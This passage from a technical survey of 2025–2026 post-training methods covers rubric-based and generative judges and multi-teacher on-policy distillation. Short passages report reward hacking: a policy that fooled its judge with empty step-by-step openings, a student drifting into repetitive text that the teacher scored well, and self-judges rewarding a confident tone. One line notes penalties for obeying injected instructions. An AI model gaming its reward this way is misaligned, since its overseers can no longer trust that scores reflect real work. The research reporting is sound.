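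Gunjal and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, tested whether criteria written for each prompt improve on a general judge. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on medical and scientific questions, with rubrics that a stronger language model wrote using reference answers. In their best method, the judge read the whole rubric and chose a single score, without adding up weighted marks. On HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, this method scored up to 28% higher, in relative terms, than training with a judge that gave one overall rating without a rubric. The comparison did not test how well rubrics withstand long optimisation.

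*Chasing the Tail*, presented at ICLR 2026, addresses over-optimisation directly, arguing that errors among the best responses matter most. The derivation of DPO helps to show why. Under its optimal policy, a response's probability is proportional to its reference probability times $\exp(r/\beta)$. Suppose $\beta = 1$ and four responses are equally likely under the reference model, with rewards of 1, 2, 8 and 9. The optimal policy gives the best response a probability of 73% and the next best 27%, while the other two share less than 0.1%. Swapping the rewards of the two worst responses would change almost nothing, but swapping those of the two best would make the policy prefer the wrong one.

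Excellent responses are rare in the policy's own output, so a reward model is trained on few of them. A developer can take them from a stronger model, but a scalar reward model may then learn to recognise that model's style rather than the quality of its responses. *Chasing the Tail* uses such responses to write rubrics. A language model compares two excellent responses and writes criteria that explain why one is better. In the paper's experiments, rubrics improved this way substantially reduced over-optimisation. This is the most direct evidence in favour of rubrics, and it implies that careless rubrics, which only separate good responses from bad, reduce over-optimisation much less.

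Judges can also reward responses that plainly contain no answer. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) describes an RL run in which a language model compared responses with reference answers. The policy stopped solving the problems and wrote only short openings such as "Let's solve this problem step by step", which the judge often marked as correct. A program that searched these responses for the answer would have given no reward.

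*DR Tulu* updated its rubrics during training as the policy's behaviour changed. It used the policy's new responses to write further criteria that could reward useful discoveries and penalise new faults. Revising a rubric is quicker than retraining a reward model, but a fault still earns rewards until a person or a model adds a criterion that penalises it.

### Is a generative judge still a reward model?

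There is a good case that these judges are still learned reward models. DeepSeek-GRM and NVIDIA's judge learned from preference data, as InstructGPT's reward model did, and both turn a response into a number that RL can maximise. Liu and colleagues call DeepSeek-GRM a reward model, and *RM-R1* describes its method as "reward modeling as reasoning". A judge that learns from a finite set of preferences can pick up the errors in them, whether it outputs a number directly or writes a paragraph first. On this view, developers in 2025 were still using the reward-model method, with a different form of model.

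The main argument against this view concerns how developers control the judge. To stop K2 from praising users' questions, Moonshot could write a rule instead of retraining a scalar model on new comparisons. A person can also read a written judgement and see which criterion decided it, although the stated reasons may not be the real ones. The judge's ability to use a reference answer is a weaker argument, because Moonshot's scalar model for k1.5 also used one.

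Prompted judges are harder to classify. Alibaba used Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to score Qwen3's responses without training it specifically for that task, but human preferences had already shaped the model during its own post-training.

If "reward model" means a scalar model, as it usually does in this literature, the 2025 recipes divide as follows:

| Recipe | What judged open-ended responses in RL | Did the judge learn from preference data? | Scalar reward model in the RL loop |
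|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | scalar reward model | yes | yes |
| Kimi K2 | K2 itself, with rubrics | yes, and from program-checked answers | none reported |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | generative reward model, with a rubric for each prompt | not stated | none reported |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | generative reward model, comparing pairs | yes | none reported |
| Magistral Medium | nothing, because RL covered only maths and code | no judge | no |

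## 2026: specialist models merged by distillation

DeepSeek trained V3.2 on reasoning, tool use and general requests in one mixed RL stage. For V4, released in April 2026, it trained a separate specialist for each kind of task and then taught a single model to imitate them all. Xiaomi had described this approach in January in its report on MiMo-V2-Flash, and NVIDIA and others also adopted it that year. The specialists are trained with rewards, while the final model learns mostly or entirely from the specialists' token probabilities.

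### How one student learns from several teachers

*MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes how Xiaomi post-trained a model with 309 billion parameters, 15 billion of them active for each token, in three stages. Xiaomi wanted to avoid a see-saw effect, in which training that improves one skill makes another worse. It first used SFT to produce a general assistant, then trained specialists in search, coding, tool use, maths, general reasoning and safety, mainly with RL. In the last stage, called multi-teacher on-policy distillation, the SFT model was the student and the specialists were its teachers.

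"On-policy" means that the student learns from its own responses. Each training step works like this:

1. The student writes a response to a prompt, such as a maths problem.
2. The teacher for that subject reads the response and calculates how likely it would have been to write each token.
3. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

SFT on the teacher's responses would be simpler, but those responses rarely contain the student's mistakes. On-policy distillation trains the student on its own responses, so when one contains an algebra error, the teacher's probabilities show how to continue from there. The teacher also adds little to the training time, because scoring a finished response is much faster than generating one.

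The student minimises the reverse KL divergence from the teacher, averaged over the tokens of its own responses:

$$D_t = \sum_v \pi_\theta(v)\,\big[\log\pi_\theta(v) - \log\pi_T(v)\big], \qquad \mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{D_1 + \dots + D_n}{n}\right].$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the student, $\pi_T$ is the teacher for that prompt, $n$ is the number of tokens in the response, and $v$ runs over every token that could appear at position $t$. The divergence is called "reverse" because the student's probabilities, not the teacher's, weight the average.

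Suppose there are only three possible tokens, A, B and C. The student gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the teacher gives them 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. The reverse KL is $0.5\ln 2.5 + 0.3\ln 0.5 + 0.2\ln 1$, or about 0.25.

Xiaomi used a cheaper version that looks only at the token the student actually wrote. It treats distillation as RL, with this advantage for each token:

$$A_t = \log\frac{\pi_T(y_t)}{\pi_\theta(y_t)}.$$

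If the student wrote A, the advantage is $\ln(0.2/0.5)$, about −0.92, so training makes A less likely. If it wrote B, the advantage is about +0.69, and if it wrote C, where the two models agree, it is zero. Averaged over the student's choices, the advantage is −0.25, the negative of the reverse KL. The version that uses only the sampled token is therefore right on average but noisy for any single token. Developers can run it with existing PPO or GRPO software by changing only the advantage calculation.

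### The rewards behind MiMo-V2-Flash

The log ratio measures how much the teacher and student disagree, not how good a response is. Yet the rewards used to train the teacher still affect it, and the DPO derivation shows how. Suppose a teacher has fully optimised a reward $r$ under a KL penalty, with the SFT model as the reference. Adding up its log ratios over a whole response gives

$$\log\frac{\pi_T(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y\mid x)} = \frac{r(x,y)}{\beta} - \log Z(x).$$

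The student starts from the same SFT model as the teacher, so at the first step its advantages for a response add up to the teacher's reward, rescaled and shifted by a constant that depends on the prompt. This is only approximate for real teachers, because no RL run fully optimises its reward and many omit the KL penalty.

Xiaomi's teachers learned from several kinds of reward. Programs and a language-model judge compared answers in maths, coding and logic with known solutions. A language model scored responses for helpfulness and safety against detailed rubrics and reference answers. Coding agents were rewarded for passing unit tests on tasks taken from real software projects, and a vision model judged web pages from video recordings of them running. Xiaomi's list of rewards doesn't include a scalar reward model trained on human preferences.

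The merging stage used rewards too. By default, Xiaomi added a second term to the advantage:

$$A_t = \log\frac{\pi_T(y_t)}{\pi_\theta(y_t)} + \alpha\,A_{\mathrm{ORM}}.$$

$A_{\mathrm{ORM}}$ is an advantage calculated from the outcome of the whole response, as in GRPO. With an $\alpha$ of 0.5 and an outcome advantage of 1, token A's advantage would rise from −0.92 to −0.42. Xiaomi attributes this term to "outcome reward models" but doesn't say whether these were trained networks or the programs and judges it had used for the teachers. *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026) reports that the later MiMo-V2.5 kept the term so that no single teacher's ability would limit the student.

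The student matched or beat its best teacher on most benchmarks:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Student before | Best teacher | Student after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | competition maths | 89.3 | 93.9 | 94.1 |
| LiveCodeBench | coding | 77.5 | 82.6 | 83.2 |
| SWE-bench Verified | fixing real software bugs | 67.8 | 74.2 | 73.4 |
| Tau2-Bench | tool use in conversation | 75.9 | 79.6 | 80.3 |
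| BrowseComp | finding obscure facts online | 42.5 | 51.7 | 45.4 |
| Arena-Hard, hard prompts | chat, judged by a model | 50.0 | 50.0 (itself) | 54.1 |
| Arena-Hard, creative writing | chat, judged by a model | 90.1 | 90.1 (itself) | 86.2 |

On BrowseComp, distillation closed less than a third of the gap between the student and its teacher. That teacher was trained with SFT rather than RL, which may have made it less similar to the student, though Xiaomi doesn't explain the result. Where no specialist outperformed the student, the best available teacher was the student itself before distillation. Creative writing still got worse, which suggests that learning from the other teachers changed how the student wrote.

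### Distillation compared with mixed RL

In *MOPD*, Ma, Wei and colleagues (2026) at Xiaomi and Peking University later tested the method against other ways of combining skills. They trained specialists in maths, instruction-following and software engineering, all from the same SFT version of the 30-billion-parameter model Qwen3-30B-A3B. They then combined the three skills in six ways, this time with no outcome reward in the distillation loss.

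| Method | Maths | Instruction-following | Software engineering | Share of the specialists' gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 50.0 | 63.4 | 35.8 | 0% |
| Specialist in each domain | 59.2 | 87.0 | 51.2 | 100% |
| Averaging the specialists' weights | 53.7 | 71.3 | 39.6 | 33% |
| RL on one domain after another | 55.2 | 86.5 | 47.8 | 78% |
| SFT on the specialists' responses | 57.5 | 87.2 | 45.8 | 82% |
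| Adding up the specialists' weight changes | 56.7 | 87.0 | 48.8 | 86% |
| RL on all domains together | 58.2 | 84.8 | 48.8 | 88% |
| On-policy distillation | 58.4 | 85.9 | 50.4 | 94% |

The maths column averages AIME 2025 and 2026, and the instruction-following column averages IFBench and IFEval. The last column is the average of the three domains' shares of the gain, each calculated separately.

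Distillation came first overall and had no weak domain, but it led mixed RL by only 0.2 points in maths, 1.1 in instruction-following and 1.6 in software engineering. The software engineering lead amounts to eight of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and the models attempted each task only once. Adding up the specialists' weight changes did nearly as well as mixed RL and needed no further training.

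Ma and colleagues also found that distillation needed far fewer samples than mixed RL. The student matched its teachers after about 25,000 samples for instruction-following and 30,000 for software engineering, while mixed RL needed 150,000 to 180,000 in each domain. These figures exclude the teachers' own training, which took at least 150,000 samples per domain, so a developer who has no specialists yet would save few or no samples overall.

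The practical advantages are more convincing. Separate teams can train the specialists at the same time, each with its own rewards and settings, and a failed run affects only one domain. With mixed RL, a team that changes the coding reward has to restart training in every domain.

### DeepSeek-V4 and more than ten teachers

DeepSeek-V4 comes in two sizes, with 1.6 trillion and 284 billion parameters. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), post-training largely followed the V3.2 recipe, except that distillation entirely replaced the mixed RL stage. DeepSeek trained specialist models for domains including maths, coding, agent tasks and instruction-following. Each specialist went through SFT on data from its own domain, then GRPO with rewards suited to that domain.

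DeepSeek also trained different specialists for different amounts of reasoning. V4 can answer immediately, reason at length or reason for as long as it can, and the specialists for each mode had different length penalties and limits during RL. More than ten teachers then trained the final model with the loss

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{E_i}\big),$$

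where $\pi_{E_i}$ is expert $i$ and $w_i$ is a weight that reflects its importance. Unlike Xiaomi's default, this loss contains no outcome reward. Taken literally, the formula compares the student with every expert on every response, but DeepSeek explains that the student should learn from the expert relevant to the task, such as the maths expert for a maths problem.

DeepSeek calculated the KL divergence over the whole vocabulary at every position instead of using only the token the student wrote. In the three-token example, it would compute the 0.25 directly rather than estimate it from values of −0.92, 0.69 or 0. DeepSeek considers the single-token method noisy and often unstable.

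The exact calculation requires a lot of storage because the vocabulary has more than 100,000 tokens. At two bytes per number, one teacher's scores for a 10,000-token response would take at least 2 gigabytes. DeepSeek instead stored the output of the teacher's last layer before its conversion to token scores. If that output had 5,000 numbers per token, the same response would take only 0.1 gigabytes. During training, the system rebuilt the full scores from these numbers one teacher at a time, so it never held more than one teacher's output layer in memory.

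Ma and colleagues found no benefit from using the teacher's 64 most likely tokens at each position instead of a single token. The student gained 91% of the specialists' improvement with 64 tokens and 94% with one, and both runs were equally stable. However, their teachers and student all came from the same SFT model, and they didn't test the full vocabulary. DeepSeek had more teachers, which may have differed more from the student because each had its own SFT stage.

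### V4 judges its own responses

Developers have traditionally used scalar reward models for tasks that a program can't easily check. DeepSeek says of its approach to these tasks in V4, "we dispense with these conventional scalar-based reward models."

DeepSeek-V4 replaced them with a generative reward model that scores responses against rubrics. V3.2 also used a generative judge with rubrics, but in V4 the policy itself is the judge, and DeepSeek used RL to improve its ability to write and evaluate responses together. DeepSeek argues that the model's reasoning ability makes its judgements more reliable. Moonshot's Kimi K2 also judged its own responses in 2025, using problems checked by programs to keep the judge accurate.

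DeepSeek still used what it calls a minimal set of diverse human annotations and relied on the model to generalise from them. It does not report how many annotations it used or what reward the judge received during RL. A program rewarded DeepSeek-GRM, the company's earlier judge, for verdicts that agreed with preference labels, and the human annotations may have served the same purpose as those labels here.

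Like K2, V4 could reward flaws in its own answers, for example by scoring a confident tone as expertise. Human annotations can correct this only if they include cases where the confident answer is worse.

DeepSeek makes four claims about this recipe without publishing ablations, which are experiments that change one part and keep the rest fixed:

- Distillation avoids the loss of performance that often comes with mixed RL or merging weights.
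- Distilling over the whole vocabulary is more stable than using single tokens.
- A policy that judges its own responses gives highly robust scores.
- This judge performs better than the older method with only a few human annotations.

Ma and colleagues provide some independent support for the first claim, using a much smaller model with three teachers. The last two claims bear most on whether scalar reward models are still needed, but outsiders can't check them. V4's benchmark results don't settle the matter, because its architecture and pretraining also changed.

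Su, Pan and colleagues (2026) applied the same pattern to judges in *RM-OPD*. They trained separate generative reward models for maths, code and safety, then distilled them into one. The see-saw effect appeared in judges too, as training a 7-billion-parameter judge on maths raised its maths accuracy from 86.6% to 96.4% but lowered its safety accuracy from 71.9% to 68.9%. Across eight benchmarks, the distilled judges scored about 5% higher, in relative terms, than judges trained with mixed RL.

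### Nemotron and other variants

NVIDIA redesigned its post-training around distillation for Nemotron 3 Ultra in June 2026. According to *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), the student first went through SFT, RL with verifiable (program-checked) rewards and a short distillation warm-up. NVIDIA then trained specialist teachers and distilled them into the student in repeated rounds. Xiaomi's student, by contrast, had only been through SFT before distillation.

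Ma and colleagues found some evidence that repeating the cycle helps. They used their distilled model as the starting point for new maths and instruction-following specialists, then distilled those too. The second round raised the student's share of the original specialists' gains from 94% to 99%.

According to *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), by October NVIDIA had trained Super by distillation after RL, but not the related model Lightning. Some of Super's benchmark scores peaked within a few steps and then fell, so NVIDIA stopped the first stage of distillation after 30 steps. In the second stage, four specialists in alignment, visual reasoning, visual tool use and video supplied 90% of the training. A frozen copy of the model from the first stage supplied the other 10%, to limit how far the student drifted.

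These variants differ mainly in how they compare student and teacher, and in whether the student also receives a reward. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model with about 250 billion parameters that learned from twelve specialists. Each prompt went to one teacher, so adding teachers didn't increase the compute needed per batch. *Micius-Flash* (November 2026) describes a model for engineering work that learned from four teachers using a forward KL loss.

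| Model | Teachers | Comparison with the teacher | Outcome reward while merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-V2-Flash | RL and SFT specialists, plus the student itself | reverse KL, single token | yes, by default |
| DeepSeek-V4 | more than ten | reverse KL, whole vocabulary | no |
| Solar Open 2 | twelve | reverse KL, whole vocabulary | no |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super, second stage | four, plus a frozen copy | an advantage for each token | none reported |
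| Micius-Flash | four | forward KL, top 32 tokens and one group for the rest | no |

Forward KL weights the average by the teacher's probabilities, so it penalises the student most for giving low probability to tokens that are likely under the teacher. Reverse KL mainly penalises the student for writing tokens that are unlikely under the teacher. If the teacher gives equal probability to two ways of starting a proof, a student trained with reverse KL can learn just one of them with little penalty, while forward KL pushes it to learn both. The developers of Solar Open 2 preferred reverse KL because it concentrates the student on the teacher's highest-probability outputs.

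On-policy distillation spread to other large developers. *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (Cui, Yan and colleagues, 2026) names the Kimi team among those using the method, and Su and colleagues name the developers of GLM, another Chinese model family. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) adds Nemotron-Cascade 2 and KAT-Coder-V2 as recipes that also train specialists and then merge them.

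### Mellum 2 avoids RLHF, and Muse Glimmer keeps it

JetBrains, which makes programming software, used only SFT and RL for Mellum 2, a 12-billion-parameter model released in May 2026, and did not merge specialists. Kojic, Bondyrev and colleagues (2026) explain in *Mellum 2 Technical Report* that they chose verifiable rewards over RLHF because a program could check the answers to every prompt in their RL data. They therefore didn't have to train a reward model, whose errors might have influenced the policy too much.

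The RL data contained about 260,000 prompts. For the version of Mellum 2 that answers without showing its reasoning, 23% of the prompts were maths, 22% code, 19% instruction-following, 14% tool use, 13% logic puzzles and similar tasks, and 9% multiple-choice questions. For JetBrains' own coding tasks, the reward was the fraction of tests that the program passed. The team limited the multiple-choice questions because too many of them made the model worse at following instructions.

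Mellum 2 used no trained reward model in RL, but it probably relied on a language model's judgement as well as on programmatic checks. Kojic and colleagues list a language-model judge for free-form outputs among the services that calculated rewards, though they don't say how many prompts used it. The choice of tasks also made it easier to do without a reward model, since JetBrains wanted a coding assistant. The model learned open-ended chat and safe refusals from examples during SFT, so RL never had to reward them.

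Meta took a different course with Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model designed to run on a personal computer. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (October 2026) lists three stages: SFT, on-policy distillation from Meta's much larger Muse Spark, and RL. The RL stage included RLHF and used "reward models, verifiers, and task-success signals". Meta doesn't say whether the reward models were scalar or generative. The stages don't include DPO, which Meta had used in every round of Llama 3's post-training and at the end of Llama 4's.

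Meta used the opposite order to DeepSeek, distilling first and applying rewards afterwards. Meta reports that adding distillation between SFT and RL consistently improved RL results, but gives no figures. With this order, rewards can still change the student's behaviour after it has learned from the teacher, so the final model doesn't have to match the teacher exactly.

Rewards also influenced Muse Glimmer's SFT data. Meta collected responses that Muse Spark had generated during its own RL and RLHF runs and kept those whose reward exceeded a threshold, a method similar to rejection sampling. If a reward model produced some of those scores, it influenced Muse Glimmer's training before the smaller model had any RL.

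Some of the RL rewards were specific to personal assistants. Meta penalised the model for sharing private information that a task didn't require, and rewarded it for passing on what was necessary. It also applied a fixed penalty whenever the model carried out an instruction that an attacker had hidden in an email or web page.

### When the teacher is too different

A stronger teacher can make a student worse. Ma and colleagues replaced their maths specialist with Qwen3-235B-A22B, a much larger model that is better at maths, and changed nothing else. These were the student's results:

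| Maths teacher | Tokens compared | AIME 2025 | AIME 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | – | 45.4 | 54.5 |
| Specialist from the same SFT model | the one written | 51.5 | 65.3 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | the one written | 45.6 | 51.6 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | teacher's top 64 | 0.9 | 0.4 |

The KL divergence between the student and the larger model was 0.19 per token at the start, compared with 0.04 for the specialist. When a teacher assigns low probability to most of what the student writes, nearly all the advantages are negative, so the student learns what to avoid but little about what to write instead.

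Muse Glimmer's teacher, Muse Spark, was also far larger than its student. But Meta had trained Muse Glimmer to match Muse Spark's token probabilities for the first 95% of pretraining, and had included Muse Spark's responses in the SFT data. The two models were probably much more similar by the time on-policy distillation began.

Cui and colleagues studied a more extreme failure, in which the teacher was Qwen3-4B and the student was Qwen3-1.7B-Base, which had not been through SFT. After training, 99.4% of the student's answers to competition maths problems reached the 8,000-token limit, and 38% were severely repetitive. The teacher's answers almost never reached the limit and were never severely repetitive. The student's accuracy still rose from 0.2% to 5.4%, and the training loss looked normal throughout.

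They explain this as reward hacking, with the teacher as an implicit reward model. Before training began, the student already wrote a few long, repetitive responses, and these scored higher under the teacher's probabilities than its better ones. A likely reason is that repeated text is easy to predict. Once a sentence has appeared five times, both models give a sixth a high probability, so the log ratio of their probabilities is close to zero for each token. An original but clumsy solution might average −0.2 per token. Training then lowers the probability of the clumsy solution more than that of the repetitive response, and repetition becomes more common.

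A recipe with no reward model in its final stage can still suffer from reward hacking. Developers usually choose a teacher because it writes good responses, but in distillation the teacher must also recognise good responses written by a weaker model. Ignoring responses that hit the length limit reduced the problem and raised average accuracy by 3.1 points. Giving the student SFT first also helped, which lends some support to recipes that start with SFT, such as Xiaomi's.

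### What students fail to learn

Even when distillation works, it may not teach the student to solve new problems. Cui and colleagues examined two successful runs with 1.5-billion-parameter models on AIME problems from 2024 to 2026. With one teacher, single-attempt accuracy rose from 20.9% to 37.1%. But the gain shrank as the models made more attempts, and the researchers found no problem that only the trained student could solve. The original student solved 73 problems at least once, while the two trained versions solved 65 and 63.

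Those counts favour the original model, which got up to 1,024 attempts at problems that only a trained version had solved in the first 256, so they don't show that distillation reduced the number of problems the model could solve. They suggest that, at least at this size, the students mostly became more reliable at producing solutions they could already find.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Limitation of On-Policy Distillation for Post-RL Consolidation*, asked what happens on tasks that the distillation data doesn't cover. They trained Qwen3-8B on three maths datasets, with either RL specialists or the larger Qwen3-32B as teachers. On the easier tests, students of single specialists reached 97% of their teachers' scores. On harder competition problems, every method left the model worse than before:

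| Training | Average change on harder tests |
|---|---|
| RL on one dataset (the specialists) | −11.4 points |
| Distillation from one specialist | −8.6 points |
| RL on two or three datasets together | −15.7 points |
| Distillation from two or three specialists | −11.2 points |
| Distillation from Qwen3-32B | −3.0 points |

The students forgot less than models trained directly with RL, which favours distillation. However, the team classified a test as "harder" if at least one specialist had lost 3% or more of the original model's score on it. This selects for forgetting by the specialists that taught the students. The last row is better evidence, because the student got worse even though Qwen3-32B was generally stronger than it on these tests.

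A controlled experiment with a 100-million-parameter model had a similar result. The researchers trained a teacher on arithmetic problems with 11 to 14 steps, then distilled it into a student on problems in the same range. On those problems, the student gained 93% to 96% of the teacher's improvement. On problems with 15 to 17 steps, which neither had trained on, the teacher also improved, but the student gained only 76% to 86% as much.

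Combining skills within a single task was harder still. Wang and colleagues distilled one teacher for code and another for long documents into the same student. The student improved on separate tests of each skill, but on coding tasks that involved long documents it did about as well as before training, and worse than either teacher. Across three pairs of skills, students scored 18% to 24% below the best teacher on the combined tasks. This is a concern for recipes that send each prompt to a single specialist, since real requests often need several skills at once.

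In these experiments, a more capable teacher and broader training data together removed the forgetting. A less demanding remedy was to mix in training that preserved the original model's behaviour. This improved scores on five of eight tests outside the training data and only slightly lowered scores on tests similar to that data. Xiaomi and NVIDIA used a frozen copy of the student as one of the teachers for a similar purpose.
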